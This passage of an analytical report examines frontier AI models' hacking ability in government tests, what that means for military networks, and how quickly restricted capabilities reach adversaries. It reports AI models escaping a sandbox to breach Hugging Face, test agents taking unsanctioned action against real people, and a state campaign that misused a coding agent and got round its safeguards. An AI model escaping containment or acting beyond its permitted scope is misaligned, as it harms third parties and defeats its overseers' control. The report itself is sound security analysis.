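The Last Ones range had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once given access. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control equipment. It got stuck among the range's ordinary office computers, so the test did not show whether it could attack the control equipment. The later version completed both ranges.

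AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has automated security controls. Experts reviewed its design, and AISI did not plant a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both of those OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

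Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on the range and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. A model with a 75 per cent success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra is very probably more reliable than that on this network. Its median cost per success was about $168, and its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for some time and was surprised by the speed of progress.

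The models' methods may matter more than how often they got in. AISI found that they did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. Armed forces run a lot of equipment for which no public stock of attack techniques exists. A model that can investigate an unfamiliar system is more worrying than one that can only repeat known techniques, which would be of little use against such equipment.

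The test had considerable limits. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. No security team monitored the network or responded, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also made a set-up mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the network would.

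That mistake would matter less if the target were a typical company, where a careless employee or an exposed server will often provide a foothold. On a classified network, gaining a foothold may be most of the work of an attack. AISI plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network. Until then, Zero Energy is much better evidence about what a model could do inside a defence network than about whether it could get in.

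AISI also called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing the range does not show the limit of the models' abilities. It thinks those abilities probably go further. OpenAI places both GPT-6.2 models in "Critical", its highest category for cybersecurity, and offers the version with fewer refusals only to approved security users.

### Tests on real software

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, unlike simulated networks, which contain only what their builders put there. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 63 per cent of the challenges rated easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the most difficult group, labelled elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed between 14 and 17 per cent of each of the first three groups. GPT-6 Astra did better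 on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that a challenge's difficulty for humans is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model.

The best-protected military systems are presumably as hard to break into as Irregular's elite challenges. But an attacker doesn't have to start with those, and most of the computers armed forces depend on are probably no better protected than the software in the easier groups.

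In September, Booz Allen, a large US defence contractor, tested models' ability to break into a network with and without a stolen employee's login. It scored them using traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than the models' own reports, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. With the login, Mythos took administrator control on every attempt. It was also the only model to break in from outside without one. Mythos scored 80 overall, and the next best model scored 49. The article's title indicates that a cheap piece of software erased this ranking, which fits findings by AISLE and others that the tools around a model are important.

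If Booz Allen could reconstruct the attacks from its logs, they left traces. A defender reading those logs at the time might have detected the attacks, although finding traces of an intruder is much easier when you already know that there was one and when it arrived.

### Models that reached real companies

The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face in July was an unplanned test of the same abilities. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI believed it had isolated the models, but they obtained credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability on their way to the company's live systems. The press covered the break-in widely, beginning on about 22 July with reports such as *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

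Since this happened to a working company, it removes one doubt about simulated networks. OpenAI also wrongly believed its own environment was sealed, despite having as much technical skill as almost anyone. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the claim that the models had gone rogue, and blame the people who disabled safeguards and then failed to enforce the boundaries of the test. That seems right, but it's not very reassuring for armed forces, whose isolated networks also depend on people setting boundaries correctly.

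*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details. AISI also had an incident, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, according to its *Incident Report*.

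### What attackers have done so far

If models can do all this, their effects should be appearing outside the laboratory, but for most of the year they were hard to see. In September, attacks had not risen to match the record number of patches that software makers were releasing, and in early November experts had still not seen such a rise in the exploitation of flaws. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, nevertheless warned of an unprecedented increase in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he expected it "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale.

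By 24 November the UK's cyber agency was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the AI tools made them faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving attackers abilities beyond those they would typically have had.

So far, attackers have mostly used AI to do more of what they were already doing, which supports the view that well-maintained networks are fairly safe. But the NCSC can only count attacks that someone notices and reports. A foreign intelligence service that had used a frontier model to find a new flaw in military software would try to avoid detection, and would probably save the flaw for a crisis. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that no state has found a flaw this way.

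The NCSC became more pessimistic after the Zero Energy result. It published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题* (陈, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, recounts that Haigh thought it possible and even likely that the newest models could breach some British organisations, given the level of security the agency usually sees. The agency advised organisations to disconnect any system that doesn't need the internet. Armed forces did that with their most sensitive systems long ago, so the value of the advice depends on how well isolation works against a model.

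### What carries over to military systems

Zero Energy is probably a fair stand-in for a contractor's office network or the unclassified side of a defence ministry, but it is a much worse stand-in for the networks on a destroyer.

In every one of these tests, the models had a live connection to the target, which they would not have on an isolated network. The Astra models succeeded by trying something, seeing what happened and adjusting. An attacker who smuggles a program onto an isolated network in a maintenance laptop may never learn what it did there, and a frontier model is far too large to smuggle in with it. The attacker would have to work out most of the attack in advance on a replica, or send a much smaller model to improvise. A rich state could try either, but none of the tests above measured how well either would work.

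Isolated networks also have weaknesses. The gateways that pass files between networks and the systems that feed them updates are software, so a model good at finding flaws might find some there. People create weaknesses too, as the neglected locks and log-ins at SIPRNet's access points showed. Once inside, an intruder may have an easier time than on the open internet, because patches can take longer to arrive when somebody has to carry them in, and operators tend to trust the isolation to keep intruders out.

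Unusual hardware gives some protection as well. Models learn largely from public text, and little of it describes the internals of equipment such as missile launchers. In March the NCSC reported that models' performance fell sharply in phases of an attack for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). That finding predates Mythos, and the experimental approach that AISI saw in December is what a model would need for unfamiliar equipment. An attacker also needs a specimen to experiment on, and while a state can buy commercial routers, it may have to steal or capture a military radio.

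Obscurity has a poor record as a defence, though. A 2018 Government Accountability Office review of American weapons under development found that testers had taken control of systems with fairly simple tools. In one case, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control. Some weapons used commercial or open-source software with the default passwords still in place, so even highly unusual systems had common weaknesses. Those tests ran from 2012 to 2017, and the services have had years to improve since. But weapons stay in use for decades, and some of that software is probably still in service.

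The same review found that operators failed to recognise intrusions by testers. On one system, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but the operators ignored it because it was always red. On another, the testers caused a crash, but the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system crashed so often. Alarms therefore don't guarantee that a network is defended, and neither AISI's ranges nor Booz Allen's logs can show how a tired watch officer would respond to a real attack.

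Good monitoring might still stop a model whose attacks are easy enough to detect. The NCSC has observed that AI attacks tend to be noisy, which is encouraging, but AISI's April tests gave the models no incentive to avoid detection. The tests therefore don't show whether the same models could stay hidden if their operators told them to, or how much this would slow them down, which is one of the most important gaps in the results.

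The more recent Ivanti audit, which concerns ordinary networks, shows that the military doesn't always know what equipment it owns. A model that searches methodically for exposed machines would be good at finding forgotten devices.

The test results look worst for armed forces when an attacker starts with a stolen login or an insider's help. Some of the Pentagon's millions of personnel and contractors will lose a password or fall for a convincing message, despite annual training. In the past, an intruder needed skilled people to turn one ordinary login into control of the network, and those people could work on only a limited number of networks at once. In Booz Allen's test, Mythos completed that step on every attempt. A stolen login or a recruited clerk is therefore more useful to a foreign intelligence service now than it was a few years ago.

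### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023, Microsoft exposed China's Volt Typhoon group, which had targeted Guam among other places. The island has major American naval and air bases that the United States would depend on heavily in a war over Taiwan. In February 2024, US agencies announced that the group had got into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years.

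The hackers mostly used valid accounts and tools that administrators use, which made them hard to distinguish from staff. US agencies believed the hackers were positioning themselves to move from office computers to the controls that run physical equipment.

China managed all this without a frontier model, but its hackers were limited by the staff needed to keep hidden access to even one small utility for five years, and by the risk each week that a technician would notice them. With a model that can break in within hours for a few hundred dollars, an attacker might no longer need to keep a hidden foothold in hundreds of networks. It could instead map them from outside, wait, and break into many of them in the week it wanted to disrupt them. Defenders would then have no long-term intruder to discover. This is speculation, since no test has measured break-ins at that scale against networks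 on alert. The attacker would also risk finding that the flaws it planned to use no longer existed.

The civilian utilities that supply bases are often small. AISI described the systems that Mythos Preview could already attack in April as small and weakly defended, and that description fits these utilities better than it fits almost any military network. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). There is no obvious reason why an American water company would be safer than a British one.

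### Where the added danger lies

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the kind of network matters so much. Suppose an attacker has a 0.3 chance of finding a usable flaw in any given system without a frontier model and a 0.9 chance with one. Suppose the attacker also has a 0.8 chance of reaching a remote-login server and a 0.02 chance of reaching an isolated weapons computer. If finding a flaw and reaching the system are independent, multiplying their chances gives the chance of a break-in.

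| System | Chance of reaching it | Break-in without the model | Break-in with the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-login server | 0.8 | 24% | 72% | 48 points |
| Isolated weapons computer | 0.02 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 1.2 points |

The model triples the chance in both cases, but the added danger to the server is 40 times as large. A headline could accurately say that AI had tripled the risk to American weapons and still leave out this difference. In this example, a commander who can afford to protect only one of the two from the new models should nearly always choose the server.

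The exception is a system whose loss would be more than 40 times as harmful. Some isolated systems probably qualify, most obviously nuclear command, and a small increase in the very small chance of losing them may deserve a lot of attention. Most systems that armed forces keep on isolated networks, such as parts databases, don't qualify.

The number of systems also matters. With a hundred isolated computers, each independent of the others, the chance of getting into at least one would rise from about 45 per cent to about 84 per cent. But this assumes that the attacker makes a separate attempt to reach each computer, which may require bribing a technician or tampering with a delivery. A model can't multiply those attempts the way it can multiply attempts on internet-facing servers.

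The example also assumes a fixed chance of reaching the system, which a model might raise in practice. It might find a flaw in a gateway, or break into the network of the maintenance contractor whose laptops connect to the weapons computer. If that raised the chance of reaching the computer from 0.02 to 0.06, the chance of a break-in would rise to 5.4 per cent, nine times the original figure. For isolated systems, the routes in are a greater concern than flaws in the systems themselves. Many of those routes run through contractors and suppliers, whose networks are among the easier ones to reach.

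For the remote-login server, by contrast, the attacker already has a 0.9 chance of finding a flaw, so a model that always found one would raise the chance of a break-in only from 72 to 80 per cent. Later models would add danger there mainly by being harder to detect, faster or better at causing harm once inside, but nearly all published tests concentrate on breaking in.

The general result would hold even if the invented numbers were far off. If the chance of reaching the isolated computer were 0.1 instead of 0.02, the server's increase would still be eight times as large as the isolated computer's. The result would fail only if isolated systems were nearly as easy to reach as connected ones, which isolation is meant to prevent.

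### From a break-in to a military effect

Every test described above ends roughly when the model has taken control of the network or reached its objective. AISI states that Zero Energy can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network. The tests therefore provide a lot of evidence about intrusion but almost none about whether an intrusion would make a brigade arrive late.

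An attacker who controlled an office network could quickly read its files, lock out its users or wipe its machines. Technicians can rebuild wiped machines if the backups survive, and staff can use telephones and paper in the meantime. A disruption of a few days would have a military effect mainly if it came at the start of a war.

More lasting harm requires knowledge of the target. An attacker who wants to delay a deployment has to know which database the planners trust, which entries matter and what the staff would do if it failed. Volt Typhoon's years inside American networks would have helped with that. Models might help too, since they can process large numbers of stolen documents quickly. The model used in the 2025 espionage campaign sorted what its operators had stolen, but it also invented results. An attacker planning a one-time attack for a particular day can't easily check whether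 the model has interpreted a port's loading schedule correctly.

Doing lasting damage to physical equipment is harder still. Opening a substation breaker cuts power only briefly if an engineer can drive out and close it. Damaging a large transformer could cut power for much longer, but an attacker would have to understand the machinery and its safety devices, which often work independently of the network. The later version of Mythos Preview cleared AISI's industrial range, so a model may be able to reach and operate simulated controls, but damaging real equipment with built-in protections would require more than that.

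Attackers who can do only limited damage to each system could compensate by hitting many systems at once. Armed forces plan for the loss of a base's power or a supplier's network by keeping generators and spare parts. But they have a limited number of people who can rebuild compromised systems, and those people can't be at thirty sites at once. Until recently, attackers were also limited by staff, because each intrusion needed its own skilled team. If AI models remove that limit for attackers before they remove it for repair crews, many small disruptions in the same week could delay a force more than one large failure would.

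There is therefore little public evidence that a foreign state could use a frontier model to switch off American weapons. A wave of break-ins at contractors, ports and utilities is much more plausible. The tests show that models can break into networks without active defenders, and Volt Typhoon's choice of targets suggests that China has thought about how to cause disruption once inside. How long the damage lasted would depend less on the model than on whether each site had backups, spare equipment and staff who had practised working without their computers.

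## How long a restriction keeps the capability from adversaries

An adversary has at least five ways around a restriction meant to stop it from using a frontier model for these break-ins. It can misuse an ordinary commercial account, get hold of a vetted user's access, steal the model's weights, train a copy on the model's answers, or wait until another developer builds an equally good model. These methods take anywhere from a day to many months, and some give the adversary much less capability than others. The restriction works only until one of them gives the adversary a model good enough for a break-in.

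### Misuse of a commercial service

The best-documented case is a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, disclosed that November and labelled GTG-1002. The operators built software that gave tasks to Anthropic's coding agent and collected the results. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent surveyed networks, exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved between machines, sorted the stolen data and wrote up its own activity. People stepped in only at a few decision points, but most of the intrusions failed.

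Independent analysts considered the tools unsophisticated and mostly open source. The novelty was how much the operators could run at once. A state service could therefore get useful work from a publicly available product, without special equipment and despite its safeguards. But it was working on servers that Anthropic monitored, and Anthropic disrupted the campaign and then described it publicly. Nearly everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, which can report only the campaigns it catches, so the public record is a lower bound on what adversaries can gain this way.

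When Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale, it expected adversaries "to be motivated to try to circumvent our safety measures", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash*. Fable 5's filters send the requests they catch to the older Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards. Given a general description of each flaw, Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80 per cent of known flaws in real open-source projects with those safeguards off, and 1 per cent with them on. In a test of building exploits, Opus 4.8 averaged about 5 points out of 16, compared with nearly 10 for Mythos Preview.

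An ordinary account is therefore not very useful to a hostile user unless they can get past the filters, in which case it is very useful. The 1 per cent figure is Anthropic's own, and a patient intelligence service would probably put more effort into beating the filters than a standard test involves.

By August 2026 attackers had an alternative to commercial products. Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the model behind those agents was also open-weight, no developer could have noticed the attack or closed the attacker's account.

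### Leaked access

The restriction on Mythos Preview was supposed to give defenders months, but unauthorised users reached the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. According to Bloomberg News, they were a few people in a private group on the chat service Discord who got in with the help of details from a data breach at another company, Mercor.

No public evidence connects the Discord group with a foreign state. But if hobbyists could get in, a professional intelligence service probably could have too, and it would have kept quiet. The public learned about the group only from a news report two weeks later.

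The risk of a leak grows with the number of vetted users. Suppose, for illustration, that each vetted organisation has a 1 per cent chance of giving an unauthorised person access during the first six months, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 per cent, and with 200 it is about 87 per cent. Expanding Glasswing brought in more defenders, but it also gave intelligence services more organisations to target.

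Leaked access is less valuable than a stolen model because the model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can see the requests, look for odd ones and shut the intruder out. An intelligence service's requests would also show Anthropic which software it was interested in.

The New York Times reported that US officials were all but certain the Chinese government had approved and directed a think tank's April request for Anthropic's Mythos. The Chinese embassy denied any connection. If the officials were right, China probably didn't have an equally good model of its own that spring, or at least wanted a closer look at Mythos.

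### Stolen weights

An adversary that stole the weights could run the model privately and indefinitely, and train away its refusals. Limiting who may buy access does not prevent this. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, so a thief who took the weights of either would have both.

Outsiders know little about how well developers protect their weights. Fortune reported that in March 2026 Anthropic left details of Mythos, then unannounced, in a public database. That mistake doesn't show how well the company guards its weights, because a developer can protect its models much better than its draft announcements. But a state intelligence service could spend a year trying to steal the weights.

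The size of a frontier model's files makes them harder to steal. The Financial Times reported industry estimates that Mythos has about 8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its files would total 8 terabytes and take about a week to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. A developer that monitors large transfers out of its data centres has a reasonable chance of noticing the theft. Size is much less of an obstacle to an insider, and every additional site that holds a copy, including a military one, must also be guarded.

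Theft also gives a large state its greatest advantage over everyone else. Such a state has the staff to recruit insiders, the money to sustain a long effort, and enough computers to run a stolen model.

### Copying a model through its answers

Elbaum points out that distillation works even if a model's weights are secret, because whoever copies the model needs only its answers. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned about large-scale Chinese distillation efforts. They called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

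How much a restriction hinders distillation depends on which answers the public can get. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, and Fable 5's filters divert cyber requests to an older model. A laboratory that trained a model on Fable's public answers would get excellent examples of ordinary programming but, unless it got past the filters, weaker examples of exploit-building. The resulting model should be worse at cyber work than at other tasks.

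In tests by CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, but in cyber ability it matched one from February 2026. The Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June, so it was about six months behind in general ability and only four months behind in cyber ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits, but that theory predicts a larger lag in cyber ability than in general ability, which GLM-5.2 did not show.

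Two models are too few to show how much cyber skill copying passes on. Chinese laboratories also train their models specifically for cyber work, as Axios reported, and this training could hide gaps left by copying. Withholding a model's cyber answers probably slows down people who want to copy them, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

### Chinese models built for anyone to use

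An adversary that can't steal or copy an American model can wait for a Chinese one. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of the threat from China's AI, reports that at least seven Chinese developers were making highly capable systems and releasing the weights by June. The adversary therefore doesn't have to depend on any one company's plans.

The most careful comparison from the summer is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two government bodies published on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and measures how far the model gets towards a complete exploit. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any instructions on the target.

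Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. K3 did not reach the highest stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times.

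K3's failure on all 41 tasks doesn't prove that it couldn't build a complete exploit. A model that succeeded 7 per cent of the time would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty, and every task involved the same piece of software. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared K3 with what a vetted user could get rather than what the public could buy. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

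In July, a restriction on the best American models still kept adversaries from getting the ability to turn a known flaw into full control of a machine. By September, it kept much less from them. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and reported a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models it tested. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, slightly above the 83.8 per cent that Mythos 5 had scored at its release, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

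Anthropic reached much the same conclusion, though developers choose which of their own results to publish. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) says that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". It also reports that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

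Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has reason to make a rival look reckless. But it also conceded that its own head start had lasted less than six months. In June it had expected many other companies to catch up in 6 to 12 months, and at least one had done so in about three.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each (Lee, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw because the fix shows where to look. Even so, the result means that open-weight models were able to build complete exploits for real software by the autumn, which K3 had not done on any ExploitBench task in July.

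### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

Tests of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, are the closest thing to a direct measurement of how long a restriction lasts. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. On a small company network called Doing Life, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

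There were too few attempts for a difference of one success to be meaningful, so the results can only be called comparable. Kimi never refused, the testers didn't need to modify it, and each successful attack cost about $42. As before, nobody was defending the networks.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted users on 9 June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The capability that Anthropic had restricted was therefore available to anyone with suitable hardware after 148 days, just under five months. This figure slightly overstates how long the restriction was effective, because Moonshot had released the model in October, before publishing its weights.

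*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from Risky Business' security newsletter *Srsly Risky Biz*, interprets a joint warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that nobody can now keep these abilities from malicious users. That seems right about the models of last spring, but each new model takes time to match. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models have solved. A government that restricts every new frontier model keeps the public a few months behind, even though each restriction soon loses its value.

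### Three months or seven

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in capability range from about three months to about seven. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a general index.

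Other estimates fall mostly between those two. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus Research measured a lag of 5.7 months on 291 cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Epoch AI found an average lag of 4 months in general ability in the first part of 2026.

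| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Cyber | Several | 5.7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available in 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

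Barry and Raschka differ partly because they measured different things. Epoch AI's estimates are two or three months longer for cyber ability than for general ability. Barry and Raschka also looked at different models, because Moonshot hadn't yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when Barry made the October estimate.

The choice of date matters nearly as much, because a lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it shrinks immediately. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the figure rose to 93 only because another 29 days had passed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's cyber estimate as a comparison with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that the estimate counts back from October. Counting back from Zhipu's announcement in August would give four or five months.

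The cyber figures are the most relevant to military networks, and AISI's results suggest leaning towards the longer end. GLM-5.2 was about 4 months behind on short, separate tasks but nearly 7 months behind on simulated intrusions, which take many steps. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it had only a few simulated networks to test on. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them, whereas an intelligence service would.

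A lag in months is also a poor measure of what an attacker can't do in the meantime. Lyptus Research found that the length of cyber task models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. It estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by the same 5.7 months, so an open-weight model could handle tasks about half as long. That is a large handicap against a difficult target, but it makes no difference against one that both models can breach.

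With a lag of five months, a restriction can be expected to last five months at most, and it will often last less against a determined state. The state could get the capability sooner through leaked access, theft or beating a public model's safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of these routes has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding each month. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail for five months is only about 46 per cent.

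### Attack tools for people without expertise

Since the spring, it has become harder for supporters of restriction to argue that cheaper models are useful mainly to experts, who know how to build the software around them. In November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses a language model to automate most stages of an intrusion, from studying the target to taking the data. The alert, printed in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks since at least August on organisations around the world, in industries including defence, semiconductors, energy and telecommunications.

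According to the FBI, ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised customers of a cloud backup service, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 accounts connected to it. The second kind of attack should worry armed forces because many small contractors share the same few suppliers of such services.

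On 5 December the FBI issued a wider warning that attackers had used such tools against critical infrastructure, "including government and law enforcement", since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents, and that people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The warnings establish that these tools are in wide use, but they do not show that the tools have harmed a military operation.

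ARTEX kept spreading after its developer took it down on 8 October, less than three months after its release. Copies and a commercial version were still circulating. A search of the internet between 1 June and 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596, or 90 per cent, first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belong to researchers and to teams testing their own networks. Taking down a dangerous open-weight model would not stop its spread either, because its developer can delete the original but not the copies.

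A tool like ARTEX still needs a model to drive it. Restrictions could keep the newest closed models out of reach, but attackers can now use several good open-weight models instead. Price won't deter many criminals. In AISI's July tests, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did worse.

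### Models that nobody has published

All estimates of the lag compare models that outsiders can test, and a state may have better ones. The security executives who signed the June letter thought Beijing probably had better ones. Similarly, Raschka writes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the public lag makes a restriction look more useful against China than it is.

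Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 shows how this could happen even without a secret programme. The company first gave the model only to selected security partners, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Working with universities and Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin and Venustech, it found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS, and more than 1,000 of the flaws were of medium or high risk. A Chinese intelligence service could presumably have joined that group, or learned what it found, more easily than anyone abroad. There is no public evidence that one did, but Beijing's wait was probably at least some weeks shorter.

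The main reply is that China lacks the computing power to get far ahead in secret. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A secret model much better than Moonshot's or Zhipu's would need a large share of China's best chips, and the companies that had to give them up would probably fall behind.

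This makes a secret lead of several years implausible, though a lead of a few months is still plausible. Beijing could concentrate its chips on one project if it wanted a cyber model badly enough, and distillation reduces the computing it would need, as Elbaum argues. American developers also have models they haven't released, so the real gap between the two countries could be larger or smaller than the public one.

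The chip shortage also slows building models much more than using them, because a service that already has a good enough model needs few chips to do a lot of damage with it. At $42 per successful attack, ten thousand successes on networks like AISI's would cost $420,000.

Russia, Iran and North Korea are unlikely to build a secret rival to Mythos. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier models, and all other countries share the rest. Unless these three steal an American model first, they will most likely get the capability when a Chinese company publishes the weights of a comparable model.

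### What each kind of adversary loses

A restriction hurts a well-funded state intelligence service the least. China's service can wait for domestic models, probably sees them early, and has the staff to pursue leaks and theft in the meantime. A restriction mainly denies it quiet, dependable access to the best model for some months after each release. The choice of an American product for GTG-1002 suggests that such access has some value. But the service already employs people who can find flaws and break into networks, so losing access mostly reduces the number of operations it can run during those months.

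A restriction probably delays proxy groups, meaning hackers who work for a state without belonging to it, longer than it delays the state itself. The state has good reason not to share a stolen frontier model with them, since a careless group could reveal the theft or lose the weights to someone else. Proxies can still use commercial accounts until a developer catches them. Otherwise they have to wait close to the full four to seven months for open weights.

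Criminals have the fewest ways around a restriction and at first gain the most from any new model, because they have the least skill. A restriction should therefore work best against them, until somebody publishes an open-weight model and somebody else publishes a tool that makes it easy to use. Both happened within months in 2026. Criminals seldom try to weaken an army, but a criminal who locks a parts supplier's computers can delay repairs as effectively as a spy could.

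In December 2026, none of these groups could openly get a model that had solved Zero Energy without passing a developer's vetting or getting around its safeguards. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, these groups will be able to download one by about the middle of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly expects open-weight models to match today's closed ones sometime in 2027.

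## Whether defenders can repair their systems in the time gained

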